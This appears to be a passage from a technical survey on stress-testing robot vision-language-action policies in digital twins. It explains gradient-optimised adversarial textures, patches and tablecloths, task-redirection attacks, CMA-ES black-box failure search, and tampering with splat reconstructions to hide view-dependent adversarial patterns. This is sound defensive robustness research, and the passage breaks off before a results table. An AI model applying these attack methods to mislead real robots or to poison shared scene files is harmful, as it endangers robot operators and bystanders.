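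Measuring mass requires a known force. If the plug has mass m, a robot lifting it with upward acceleration a has to apply a force of m(g + a), and the robot's control signals carry information about that force. *D-REX* (Lou, Zhang et al., 2026) combines these signals with video in a differentiable simulator, and uses the simulator's gradients to estimate the object's mass. It reports accurate estimates for objects of various shapes and masses, and uses them to train grasping policies that take force into account.

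An error in the simulated mass can make a learned grip too weak to hold the real object. Two fingers pressing with force N each can hold an object still only if the maximum friction force, 2μN, is at least the object's weight, mg. A 200-gram plug with a friction coefficient μ of 0.4 needs about 2.5 newtons per finger. If the plug's mass is only 100 grams in the twin, a policy can succeed there with half that force and drop the real plug every time.

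Many systems still guess these values. Jain and colleagues assume a standard density unless the user enters a mass, and *SimFoundry* gets estimates of mass and friction from a vision-language model. When recordings of real motion are available, Gu and colleagues run simulations with different values and choose those that best reproduce the motion. In seven tests covering friction, bounciness and pendulum length, this method's average error was 4.2%, compared with 25.0% for handbook-style values from a language model and 119.4% for simulator defaults. Some of the other methods they compared could not handle every test.

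Soft objects need many more parameters. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) models a plush toy and a rope as thousands of small masses joined by springs. Three cameras record a person handling the object, and a program adjusts each spring's stiffness until the simulated object moves like the real one.

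### Aligning the robot and its cameras

The manufacturer's files give the robot's exact shape, which makes it a convenient reference for the rest of the scene. Zhang and colleagues first line up the scan with the robot model roughly by hand. An algorithm then repeatedly matches nearby points and moves the scan to reduce the distances between them. Each blob on the arm joins the nearest link, the rigid section between two joints. When the arm moves, a blob on link ℓ follows it:

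$$\mu'=R_\ell\,\mu+t_\ell,\qquad \Sigma'=R_\ell\,\Sigma\,R_\ell^{\top}$$

where R and t are the link's rotation and displacement from its scanned position.

A phone and a robot camera record the same bin in slightly different colours. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues take five real images with the robot's cameras, render the twin from the same viewpoints and fit a quadratic formula that converts one set of colours to the other.

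The twin also has to render quickly enough for training. *GS-Playground* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) renders 10,000 images a second at 640 × 480 pixels on one graphics card. This is the total for 2,048 copies of a scene, so each copy gets about five images a second. If a bin-picking robot has two cameras that each record ten images a second, one second of rendering would produce about 500 seconds of experience, not counting the time for physics and training. To reach this speed, *GS-Playground* discards about 70% of the blobs, which slightly reduces image quality.

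Jia and colleagues trained a block-grasping policy entirely in simulation, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 real trials. When they trained the same network in each of three other simulators, it failed all 20 trials. They attribute the failures to simulated images that looked unlike the real scene. The physics engines also differed, so the test does not isolate the effect of splatting.

Splatting handles lighting changes poorly, which limits the attacks it can simulate. The blobs store the colours the camera recorded, including shadows and highlights, so if the search switches off a lamp in the twin, the shadows from its light stay on the bin wall. Darkening the whole image can imitate a change in overall brightness but not a moved lamp. To test the lamp failures in the threat model, a team needs a separate scan for each lamp setting or a mesh-based scene whose materials respond to simulated light.

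### One twin, many cousins or a hand-built simulator

Digital cousins vary a digital twin's objects and layout but keep their function. For example, a mug may get a different handle, or a spoon may move from beside a plate onto it. A hand-built simulator, such as LIBERO, starts from a designer's choices instead of a scan.

| | Single twin | Many cousins | Hand-built simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under 20 minutes of human work and an hour in total per scene with PolaRiS | The cost of a twin, plus computer time to generate and check each variant | Manual modelling of objects, materials and lights, after which many teams can reuse it |
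| Coverage | The scanned place and small changes to it | New objects, layouts and tasks related to the scanned place | Anything the designer models, with no necessary link to a real site |
| Main risk | The policy learns the quirks of one scan | Some variants are unrealistic or physically wrong | Images and physics differ from the site |
| Best use | Attacking and testing a known workplace | Training for places and parts that may change | Controlled comparisons and changes of lighting |

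In *SimFoundry*, reconstruction takes about five minutes per object. Another three minutes of manual adjustment per object raised surface scores from 0.81–0.92 to 0.93–0.99.

The same project tested whether cousins help real robots. For each task on its two-armed robot, the team trained one policy on 1,000 demonstrations with the twin's objects and another on 1,000 demonstrations split among the twin and nine object cousins. When the robot had to put an unfamiliar pot on a stove, success rose from 14% to 64%. For an unfamiliar item of trash, it rose only from 2% to 8%. Across all 12 real-world comparisons on two types of robot, the average gain was 15 percentage points. More cousins did not always help, as success with the unfamiliar pot was 38% with one cousin, 16% with three and 64% with nine.

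The evidence for other kinds of cousin is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The detailed tables show that the average gains of 21% from varied layouts and 40% from related tasks come from simulation, although the abstract describes them as real-world results.

Gu and colleagues varied the number of simulated worlds from 10 to 1,000 while keeping the number of demonstrations at 1,000. Success at stacking cups in 100 unseen simulated scenes rose steadily, so variety helped even without more demonstrations. In a related test, their final policy succeeded in 93% of trials in the original twin and 73% in unseen scenes. Before a further round of training on the system's corrections of its mistakes, the policy had succeeded in 49% of trials in unseen scenes.

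Cousins are a form of domain randomization with more realistic content. For the bin-picking arm, a reasonable plan is to search for attacks in an accurate twin of the cell and train with cousins, so that the policy learns to resist those attacks in more than one setting.

### Comparing the twin with the real robot

The usual check is to run the same policies in the twin and on the real robot, then compare their success rates. If policy i has real success rate xᵢ and simulated success rate yᵢ, the Pearson correlation is

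$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line. A second measure, mean maximum rank violation, looks at the order of the policies. For each policy, it finds the largest real difference from any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and then averages these differences. A perfect ranking gives zero.

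Both measures can look excellent even when the twin gets the success rates badly wrong. In *SimFoundry*, three policies had to open a drawer, put a marker pen inside and close it. They succeeded in 48%, 60% and 32% of real trials but only 4%, 20% and 0% of simulated ones. The simulated ranking is still correct, and r is 0.915. An engineer could use this twin to choose the best policy but not to estimate how often it will fail. The correlation is also based on only three policies, and three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would produce one at least this high about 13% of the time.

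Zhang and colleagues used more policies and controlled the starting positions closely. They trained four types of policy on 39 to 60 real demonstrations per task, with no simulated data, and tested copies saved at different stages of training. The tasks were to pack a plush toy into a small box (20 starting positions), thread a rope through a clip (27) and push a T-shaped block to a target (16). Each copy was trained on one task and attempted it from every starting position, both in simulation and on the real robot. An image of the simulated starting position, laid over the live camera view, helped the operator place the real object to match.

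The study also tested which parts of the twin mattered, by removing the colour correction or replacing the fitted physics with cruder values. The final comparison used IsaacLab, a general-purpose simulator. The table gives the correlation r in each case.

| Simulator | Toy packing | Rope threading | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete twin | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
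| Without fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab | Could not simulate the toy stably | 0.237 | 0.649 |

Colour had the largest effect on block pushing and physics on packing the soft toy, so a team cannot tell from one task which part of its twin needs the most work. The high correlations are partly due to the choice of policies. Early copies often fail and later ones usually succeed, and this wide spread makes a high r easier to obtain. Individual success rates are also uncertain, with only 16 to 27 trials per copy. When Zhang and colleagues ran 200 simulated trials per copy, the lowest correlation was still 0.897.

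Jain and colleagues tested general-purpose policies in places the policies had not been trained on. They built twins of six real scenes at several institutions and ran five VLAs, with 20 real and 50 simulated rollouts for each policy in each scene. Policies earned partial credit for steps such as reaching or lifting the object. The average correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.83.

To reach that figure, Jain and colleagues trained every policy for 1,000 more steps before the simulated tests, on a mixture of 90% original data and 10% simulated demonstrations. The roughly 350 demonstrations came from 15 other rebuilt scenes, so the policies did not practise the test tasks. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. The *SimFoundry* team omitted it when comparing the two systems, and found a mean correlation for PolaRiS more than 0.59 below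 SimFoundry's. That comparison shows how much PolaRiS depends on the extra training, but it is not a fair test of the complete method.

The step also creates a problem for adversarial training, because the policies tested in the twin differed slightly from the original ones that ran on the real robot. An attack on the adjusted policy may not work on the original, and the original may have weaknesses that the adjusted one lacks. A team should either put the adjusted policy on the robot or repeat the attacks against the policy the robot will use.

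PolaRiS tolerated moderate errors in physics. With random changes of up to 20% in friction and mass and 10% in the strength of the robot's controller, r stayed at 0.76 or higher, although every policy succeeded less often. By contrast, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO after training for it, but their real performance ranged from poor to good.

### Why ordinary tests say little about attacked scenes

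These correlations are averages over ordinary scenes, so they can miss a flaw in the twin that an attack search would find. Suppose a bump in the mesh makes every policy fail when the plug lies in one corner of the bin, although the real corner is smooth. If the plug starts there in 2% of rollouts, each policy loses about two points of simulated success, the ranking stays the same and r hardly changes. But a search over plug positions will find that corner and record a failure rate of 100%. Retraining then adapts the policy to a bump that the real bin doesn't have.

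The twin can also miss real weaknesses, which is harder to notice than finding false ones. If a reflection from a moved lamp confuses the real policy but the twin cannot produce that reflection, the search will never find the weakness. Ordinary paired tests will not reveal it either, because they leave the lamp in place. Similarly, a colour correction fitted to five images of grey tables and metal arms may be wrong for the bright colours of an optimised printed patch.

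Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence about individual failures. They replayed the real robot's commands in their twin, so the comparison tested only the physics, not the policy or the camera images. The twin gave the same result as the real rollout in 79% of cases for the toy, 87% for the rope and 91% for the block. The share of simulated failures that were also real failures is more useful for an attack search, and it was 84% for the toy, 76% for the rope and 87% for the block. About one in four rope failures in the twin had therefore been a success on the real robot. These figures may be pessimistic because a replay cannot correct its course as a policy can. But they come from ordinary scenes, and they would probably be lower for a search that favours flaws in the simulator.

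The best check is to test individual attacked scenes on the robot before retraining. A team could take 30 scenes in which the search made the policy fail and 30 random scenes from the same permitted set, recreate all 60 and record two rates:

- the share of simulated failures that also happen on the real robot, which shows how much of the search's output is genuine
- the share of simulated successes that fail on the real robot, which shows how much the twin misses

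If the robot also fails in the real versions of 24 of the 30 attacked scenes, the estimated real failure rate for such scenes is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. That is precise enough to detect a badly misleading digital twin. The same test applies to methods that predict failures by editing camera images instead of rebuilding the scene.

### Tampering with the reconstruction

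An attacker could also corrupt the twin itself. The threat model for the bin-picking arm covers objects near the robot, so it needs a separate entry for the photographs and files used to build the twin.

*AdvSplat* describes attacks that ruin the reconstruction by making small changes to the photographs' pixels. Fitting is vulnerable because it assumes the photographs are accurate. If the photographs are inconsistent in ways that no solid scene could produce, the program may add or distort blobs to reduce the loss. The attacker needs access to the images after they leave the camera and before fitting, for example on a shared server.

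*ComplicitSplat* deals with malicious splat files. The worked pixel example gave each blob a single colour, but splatting normally lets the colour change with the viewing direction so that a blob can reproduce a highlight. An attacker can use this feature to hide a pattern. A bin wall may look plain from where an engineer inspects the scene but show an adversarial image to the robot's wrist camera. The renderer is working as designed, so there is no software fault to detect. This matters to teams that download scenes from others, for example through the online sharing hub that Jain and colleagues provide.

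*DefenseSplat* filters the photographs to remove adversarial changes before fitting the reconstruction. This can't repair a malicious reconstruction file that someone else has already built. Filtering may also remove fine detail that the robot needs, so a team should compare the filtered reconstruction with measurements of small parts.

Two simple checks help detect malicious files. The first is to render the twin from the robot's own camera positions, including those along a typical grasp, and compare the results with fresh photographs. The second is to render the scene again without the direction-dependent part of the colours. Highlights on metal will disappear, but a large change on a matt surface such as a cardboard box is worth investigating. A team should also save the output of every build it approves. *SimFoundry* relies on remotely hosted models that can return different results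 for the same input, so running the build again may not reproduce the scene that passed the checks.

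## Finding attacks with gradients through a renderer

Once a team has a threat model and a checked twin, it can search for the permitted changes that harm the policy most. This search is the inner maximum of the min-max formula. Gradients make it much faster for changes to surface appearance. A printed patch of 50 × 50 coloured squares has 7,500 colour values, far too many to test one by one in rollouts, but a single gradient calculation shows how a small change to each value would affect the robot's action.

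### From an action back to a colour

An ordinary renderer turns surface colours into pixels. A differentiable renderer also calculates how much each pixel would change if a surface colour changed slightly. The policy is a neural network, so its gradients show how the action depends on each pixel. The chain rule multiplies these effects together:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial O}\cdot\frac{\partial O}{\partial T}$$

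T is the texture (the colours of the surface), O is the camera image, a is the action and L is the loss that the attack is meant to increase.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, use this chain to find harmful textures for objects that a robot handles. Their basic objective is to maximise the expected deviation of the action:

$$\max_{T\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,m}\Big[\big\|\,\pi(O_{t,m}(T),\,l)-a^{*}_{t,m}\big\|\Big]$$

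Here π is the policy, l is the instruction, t is the time step and m is the camera view. The reference action a* is the action the policy would take at the same time step if the object had its original texture.

A common way to solve such a problem is to repeat a small update called a projected gradient step:

$$T_{k+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big[\,T_k+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_T L)\,\big]$$

Each colour moves by a fixed amount η in the direction that increases the loss. If a colour leaves the permitted set 𝒮, the projection Π then moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

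Suppose a label on the bin wall has two grey squares, each with an original brightness of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adversary may change each square's brightness by up to 0.10 from its original value, and earlier updates have brought them to 0.56 and 0.47. The bin is dim, so each camera pixel has 0.8 times the brightness of its square. The policy's sideways command rises by 3 cm per unit of brightness in the first pixel and falls by 5 cm per unit in the second. The loss is the squared deviation of the command.

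| | First square | Second square |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the pixel so far | 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048 | 0.8 × (−0.03) = −0.024 |
| Effect on the command | 3 × 0.048 = 0.144 cm | −5 × (−0.024) = 0.120 cm |
| Gradient of the loss | 2 × 0.264 × 3 × 0.8 = 1.27 | 2 × 0.264 × (−5) × 0.8 = −2.11 |
| Brightness after a step of 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Brightness after projection | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Before the update, the two effects add up to a deviation of 0.264 cm. After one step, the deviation is 3 × 0.080 + 5 × 0.064 = 0.56 cm, roughly double. The search has to start from a small random change because the deviation and the gradient of its square are both zero with the original colours.

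A large deviation in a policy's actions does not always make the task fail. In *UniTexture*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) optimised textures for a plate to push the actions of π0.5 in a chosen direction. The policy succeeded in 33% of rollouts when the target was upward motion and 91% when it was downward motion, probably because a gripper reaching for an object has to move down anyway.

### Rendering the object apart from its background

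Ordinary robot simulators block this calculation at the renderer. LIBERO runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine that returns images but not the gradients of their pixels with respect to surface colours. Rewriting the whole simulator would be a large job, so Chen and colleagues leave MuJoCo running and use a second program, Nvdiffrast, to render only the attacked object. They then combine the two images:

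$$O=m\odot x_{\text{object}}+(1-m)\odot x_{\text{background}}$$

The mask m is 1 where the object is visible and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The background has no gradient, but none is needed because its colours stay fixed.

The object has to look the same in both renderers, so MuJoCo passes its position, the camera's position and the lighting to Nvdiffrast at every step. With the original textures, OpenVLA's failure rate in the combined images was within 1.2 percentage points of its rate in ordinary MuJoCo images. The attack was weaker without this alignment, with OpenVLA's failure rate falling from 88.1% under the full method to 76.8% without matched lighting and 65.8% without matched geometry. Rendering the entire scene in Nvdiffrast gave a failure rate of 84.6% and took about 25 seconds per update instead of seven.

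A twin built with 3D Gaussian splatting already has a differentiable renderer, because fitting the blobs requires one. In principle, a team could use it to attack the colours of a scanned surface directly. The studies in this section used conventional mesh scenes, so they do not show how well that would work.

Chen and colleagues tested their textures on four policies. The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites.

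| Policy | Original texture | Random noise | Optimised texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% |

The noise column serves as a control and shows that unfamiliar appearance explains only a small part of the increase in failures. The attack also suits retraining because a new texture leaves the object's shape and position unchanged, so the task remains physically possible. Failure rates rose sharply even when each colour value could change by only about 6% of its range. Compressing the camera images, blurring them or adding noise left the failure rate at about 87%, so image filtering is not a substitute for retraining.

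### Many views, lights and moments

A texture optimised on one image depends on that image's exact pixels. On a real robot, the pixels differ because the printer shifts the colours, the lamps don't match the simulated ones, and the viewing angle changes as the arm moves. The usual remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to change the conditions at random before each update. Chen and colleagues vary the object's pose, the viewpoint, the distance, and the image's brightness, contrast and blur. The search optimises the attack's average performance across these conditions, so it favours patterns that work under many of them.

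The attack must also work at the critical moments of a rollout, which can last hundreds of steps. A small error is more likely to ruin the task while the gripper closes on an object than while the arm waits. To find the critical frames, Chen and colleagues convert each frame into numerical features and measure the speed and acceleration at which they change. They scale both measures from 0 to 1, take the larger as the frame's score s, and weight the frame in proportion to exp(s/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. In one example, the relative weight was 0.20 at the start, 0.37 while reaching, 0.90 during the grasp and 0.32 while carrying the object. With this weighting, OpenVLA failed in 88.1% of rollouts, compared with 82.1% for equal weights and 69.0% for a texture optimised on a single frame.

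The pattern remains more effective under changes of view when it is attached to a solid object. In simulation, a flat patch pasted onto the image made the policy fail every time from the original viewpoint, but only 67.4% of the time when the camera angle varied. With the object textures, the failure rate stayed above 80% under changes in camera angle, object rotation and position. On a real Franka arm with 3D-printed objects, the textures caused failure in about 67% of trials. A flat patch caused failure in 41% to 51% of trials, or 50% to 57% when its optimisation included random transformations.

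Wrist cameras make the problem harder because both distance and angle change constantly. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) optimised a pattern to draw a gripper towards the wrong object. They compared a patterned bottle with a flat patch optimised in the same way. Seen almost face-on, the bottle attracted the gripper in 78% of simulated episodes and the patch in 73%. At angles of 70° to 90°, the rates fell to 34% for the bottle and 11% for the patch, which did worse because it appeared as only a sliver in the image.

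The order of training views also mattered. The camera sees only coarse shapes from far away and picks up fine detail close up. Optimising from far to near redirected the gripper in 80% of episodes, compared with 74% for distances in random order and 67% for near to far. Lee and colleagues also tried an objective that just pushed the action away from its normal value. It caused failure in 15% of episodes, compared with 82% for the objective that drew the gripper to the bottle. Under the simpler objective, the bottle left the camera's view and the policy recovered, so an attack on a wrist camera has to keep the adversarial object in view.

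Printed cubes and cylinders redirected the gripper of a real Fetch robot 50% to 73% of the time, compared with 72% to 76% in simulation, with 30 real-world trials per object and setting. The rate fell to between 33% and 37% under changing light from a monitor. Static changes in brightness had a smaller effect, so a team that expects moving shadows or flashing lamps should include those lighting changes in the search.

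### Objects, patches and tablecloths

Changing the texture of a task object requires a new pattern for each shape. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, instead put a flat patch, 25 cm square, on the surface beneath the object. Their method, OAPA, projects the patch into the images from a fixed camera facing the scene and from the wrist camera, and uses depth to hide any part that lies behind something else. Gradients from both images together update the patch's colours. The objective changes the policy's internal features just before it produces an action, rather than pushing actions in a set direction, so one patch can work across tasks that need quite different movements.

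The patch's position had a large effect. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49% of rollouts with the patch under the task object and in 75% with the same patch in the centre of the table. When the team moved the patch beneath the second object in two-object tasks, only 10 of 300 rollouts across five policies succeeded. In 253 of the 290 failures, the robot had handled the first object correctly. An attacker can therefore choose which part of a task fails by moving the printed patch, without computing a new pattern.

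A tablecloth covers more of the image and does not depend on any particular object. *RefCloth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) optimised a pattern for a 60 × 40 cm cloth on 296 recorded frames from four LIBERO tasks, using OpenVLA-OFT. Each update turned, mirrored or shifted the pattern on the cloth, so that the attack would not depend on any region being in a particular place. The fixed pattern was then tested on π0 and π0.5 in all 40 tasks of the four suites. Moving the pattern during optimisation was essential for transfer, as π0.5 succeeded in 96% of rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial without it and 60% with it.

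The patterned cloth also had the largest effect when both cameras saw the pattern. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeded in 98% of rollouts with a plain cloth. The rate was 88% when only the main camera saw the pattern, 75% when only the wrist camera did, and 34% when both did, well below what the two separate drops would suggest. Training on attacks against one camera at a time would miss much of this weakness.

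The table compares success rates for π0 when each team optimised its pattern on a different policy.

| Surface | Pattern optimised on | No attack | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task object itself | OpenVLA | 95% | 89% | 60% |
| Patch under the object | FastWAM | 93% | 76% | 24% |
| Tablecloth | OpenVLA-OFT | 90% | 56% | 13% |

FastWAM is a world action model, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The three rows come from different teams with different versions of π0, so small differences mean little. But the larger surfaces lowered success more even with random patterns, and a test on the cloth also suggests that area matters. When the objective from EDPA, an earlier patch attack, was used to optimize two patches in the camera images, π0 succeeded 49% of the time. When it was used to optimize the cloth, π0 succeeded 14% of the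 time. The cloth attack also used more updates, which may explain part of the gap.

The size limit in the threat model therefore affects the result at least as much as the choice of algorithm. The 18 cm patch in the bin-picking example has about half the area of the OAPA patch and less than one-seventh the area of the cloth. A team that allows a patterned mat under the bins should expect its robot to succeed much less often than a team that allows only a small sticker.

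### Patterns that work on one policy only

Attacks often exploit quirks of the policy that supplied the gradients. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that one earlier kind of patch, optimised to disturb a policy's actions, resembled the robot's gripper. Their own method targets the policy's visual features, which different policies are more likely to share. It also makes small changes to each training image to weaken the patch's effect, then optimises the patch to overcome them. A patch optimised on a version of OpenVLA trained in simulation cut the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 98% to 6%. When the gradients came from an OpenVLA model trained on real-robot data, the success rate fell only to 40%. Both results involve closely related policies, which makes transfer easier.

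Evidence conflicts on whether object textures transfer between less similar policies. Chen and colleagues report that textures optimised on OpenVLA made π0.5 fail in 28% to 37% of rollouts. Dai and colleagues also optimised textures on OpenVLA, but π0.5 still succeeded in 92% to 97% of rollouts. *RefCloth* ran the published *Tex3D* code on OpenVLA-OFT and tested the resulting bowl on other policies. π0 succeeded in 151 of 160 rollouts with the attacked bowl and 154 with an unattacked copy, while π0.5 succeeded in 158 and 159 respectively. The objectives, objects and policy versions differed, so none of these results refutes the others, but together they make transfer from object textures look unreliable.

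An attack can appear to transfer when the policy just performs worse on unfamiliar surfaces in general. Dai and colleagues ran controls on LIBERO-Spatial that separate these two effects for a bowl, with 100 rollouts in each condition.

| Image of the bowl | OpenVLA success | π0.5 success |
|---|---|---|
| Original simulator image | 84% | 99% |
| Original texture, rendered separately | 77% | 99% |
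| Random noise | 53% | 98% |
| Texture optimised on the same policy | 25% | 40% |

Random noise accounts for about half of OpenVLA's total drop but almost none of π0.5's. OpenVLA might therefore gain a good deal from ordinary domain randomization of textures, while π0.5 needs textures found by gradient search. Gradients for retraining should come from the policy the team intends to improve. Attacks computed with other policies' gradients are still useful as a separate test of what an outsider without a copy of that policy could do.

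### Optimising on the states the robot reaches

These methods do not pass gradients through the physics engine, so they calculate how a colour affects the next action, but not how that action changes later camera images. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of this omission. The attacks in the paper try to make the robot complete a different task from the one in its instruction, such as turning on a stove instead of placing an object.

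The standard method records successful rollouts of the other task and adjusts the perturbation until the policy's actions on the recorded frames match the recorded actions. But those actions may be wrong once the attacked robot strays from the recorded path. Ye and colleagues instead run the robot under the current perturbation and record the states it reaches. At each state, they give the same policy a clean image and the other task's instruction, and use the resulting actions as new targets. They concentrate the updates on the point where progress stalls, but keep earlier states in the calculation so that the perturbation remains effective there.

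The table gives the average share of rollouts in which five VLAs completed the attacker's task on LIBERO.

| Perturbation | Scene layouts | Recorded frames | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel | Used in the search | 46.9% | 85.2% |
| Small change to every pixel | New | 43.2% | 75.9% |
| Patch | Used in the search | 46.6% | 53.5% |
| Patch | New | 46.2% | 50.6% |

The large gains came from changing every pixel, which requires access to the camera feed. For patches, which are closer to what a visitor could bring into the cell, the gain was only four to seven points. One policy, StarVLA's OFT model, was slightly harder to redirect with the closed-loop patch, at 19.2% compared with 23.6%. When printed patches were tested on a real arm, the closed-loop patch succeeded in 8 of 15 trials and the other patch in 4 of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

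In tests on one policy, refreshing the targets and focusing on stalled progress both contributed to the gain for whole-image changes. Recorded targets redirected the policy in 43.6% of rollouts, refreshed targets in 58.4%, and refreshed targets with the focus on stalled progress in 89.2%. The closed-loop search also took about 89 minutes per task instead of 396, because it needed far fewer gradient updates. However, it needed about 50 rollouts per task, which is easy in a simulator but slow on hardware.

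In defensive training, optimising attacks on recorded frames can make a policy look more robust than it is, because the attacked robot may never visit the states in those frames. Running the robot between attack updates gives a tighter lower bound on the worst-case failure rate.

### A renderer unlike the real camera

Like any search in a twin, a gradient search can exploit errors in the simulation. If the differentiable renderer makes a surface too bright or too sharp, the search may find a pattern that works only because of that error.

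Large surfaces make the mismatch worse. When *RefCloth* rendered the same plain cloth in both the differentiable renderer and the simulator, OpenVLA-OFT's internal features differed by 9% to 26%. An objective that compares an attacked image from one renderer with a clean image from the other counts this difference as part of the attack's effect. *RefCloth* renders the clean reference through the differentiable renderer too, which cancels the constant part of the error. π0.5's average success rate was 49.0% under the resulting attack, compared with 61.5% under the attack optimized with mixed renderers. The cloth has not been tested physically, so the effects of real fabric, folds and lighting are unknown.

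Dai and colleagues correct the renderer before the attack. They adjust its lights and the object's shininess until the rendered object matches the simulator's images, then freeze these settings. A team working with a real bin could do the same with photographs from the robot's cameras, including some of brightly coloured test prints.

### No usable gradient

Some policies provide no gradients, for example when the supplier offers access only through a remote service. In other cases a gradient exists but is of little use because the outcome changes abruptly. A small change in colour usually changes the pixels smoothly, but moving a plug by a millimetre can decide whether the gripper touches it, and so whether the attempt succeeds. Most of the natural conditions in the bin-picking threat model, including bumps, delays and changes of pose, can cause similarly abrupt changes.

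Even for textures, a search without gradients can work better. *DMT-Attack* (2026) describes a search that uses an image generator to propose ordinary-looking tablecloth patterns and repeatedly improves them using rollout results. It needs no gradients through the policy or the renderer, though it uses the policy's attention maps. On π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, its average attack success rate was 57.9%, compared with 44.7% for the gradient-based patch by Lu and colleagues.

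## Finding failures by trial when no gradients are available

A black-box search treats the policy and the simulator as one function. The inputs are the settings of a scene, such as the angle of the plug in the bin, and the output is a score for how badly the rollout went. The search uses only these scores, so it needs no gradients from the policy or the simulator. The simplest version draws settings at random. An evolution strategy does better by using the scores from each round of rollouts to choose which settings to try next.

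### How the search moves towards failures

*Eva-VLA* uses a method called CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. As Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains, the method keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the settings and updates it after every round. A round starts by drawing λ candidates:

$$x_k=m+\sigma\,y_k,\qquad y_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,C),\qquad k=1,\dots,\lambda$$

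Here m is the centre of the distribution and σ is the overall step size. The covariance matrix C gives the distribution its shape, including which settings tend to rise and fall together. The program runs a rollout for each candidate and sorts the candidates from most to least harmful. The new centre is a weighted average of the top μ candidates:

$$m'=\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}w_i\,x_{i:\lambda},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\mu}w_i=1$$

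where x with the subscript i:λ is the candidate in place i, and the most harmful candidate has the largest weight. Hansen suggests keeping about half the candidates and reducing the weights in equal steps.

The shape changes as well. *CMA-ES with Two-Point Step-Size Adaptation* (2008) gives the usual update as

$$C'=(1-c_1-c_\mu)\,C+c_1\,p\,p^{\top}+c_\mu\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}w_i\,y_{i:\lambda}\,y_{i:\lambda}^{\top}$$

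The first term keeps most of the old shape. The middle term uses the vector p, a running record of the centre's recent moves, to stretch the distribution along the direction the centre has been moving. The last term stretches the distribution towards the candidates that did the most harm in this round. The learning rates c₁ and c_μ control how quickly the shape changes.

Suppose a search for the bin-picking arm varies the plug's angle and its sideways offset from the middle of the bin. The search starts at 0° and 0 cm, with standard deviations of 20° and 2 cm and no correlation between the two. The score is how far the robot's actions deviate from normal, plus a bonus of 10 if the rollout fails.

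| Candidate | Angle | Offset | Deviation | Result | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 2 cm | 0.9 | Failure | 10.9 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 10° | 3 cm | 0.6 | Failure | 10.6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 20° | 1 cm | 0.7 | Success | 0.7 | 1/6 |
| 4 | −10° | 1 cm | 0.4 | Success | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 10° | −2 cm | 0.3 | Success | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | −20° | −2 cm | 0.2 | Success | 0.2 | 0 |

The new angle is 30/2 + 10/3 + 20/6 = 21.7°, and the same sum for the offset gives 2.17 cm. To update the shape, the program measures the top three candidates in starting standard deviations, which gives y = (1.5, 1.0), (0.5, 1.5) and (1.0, 0.5). With the default learning rates for two settings, c₁ = 0.149 and c_μ = 0.103, the covariance matrix changes from the identity matrix to

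$$C'=\begin{pmatrix}1.29&0.51\\0.51&1.28\end{pmatrix}$$

The correlation between angle and offset is now 0.40, so the next round will more often combine a large angle with a large offset. The distribution has become 34% wider along the diagonal where angle and offset increase together, and 12% narrower across it.

A separate rule adjusts the step size σ. It increases σ when the centre's recent moves point in the same direction, because the steps are too short, and decreases σ when the moves cancel out, because the centre is circling around one place.

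The update depends only on the order of the scores. Candidate 2 made the task fail, so it ranks above candidate 3 despite its smaller deviation. A bonus of 1,000 would have produced the same new centre, because the bonus only has to be larger than any difference in deviation.

The method suits problems with few settings. A covariance matrix for the 7,500 colour values of a printed patch would have about 28 million separate entries, and the default c₁ would fall from 0.149 to less than one ten-millionth, so the shape would barely change in any practical number of rounds. Gradients are therefore better for choosing a patch's colours, while an evolution strategy can choose where to put the finished patch.

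### Rotation, light and patch position in Eva-VLA

*Eva-VLA* searches separately over the orientation of objects, the position of a light and the position of a printed image on the table. Each search scores scenes much as in the example, by deviation plus a bonus for failure, and stops early if the scores level off.

For π0.5, objects lying on their sides may account for part of the gap between random rotations (35% failure) and searched ones (86%). An earlier version of the paper helps test this because it allowed rotation only around the vertical axis, by up to 90° either way, which kept every object upright. In that version, the light had a fixed size and brightness and could move anywhere in the workspace, and the printed image could move within the middle third of the table's length and width.

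The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites from the earlier version. Without any change to the scene, OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of rollouts and OpenVLA-OFT in 4.7%.

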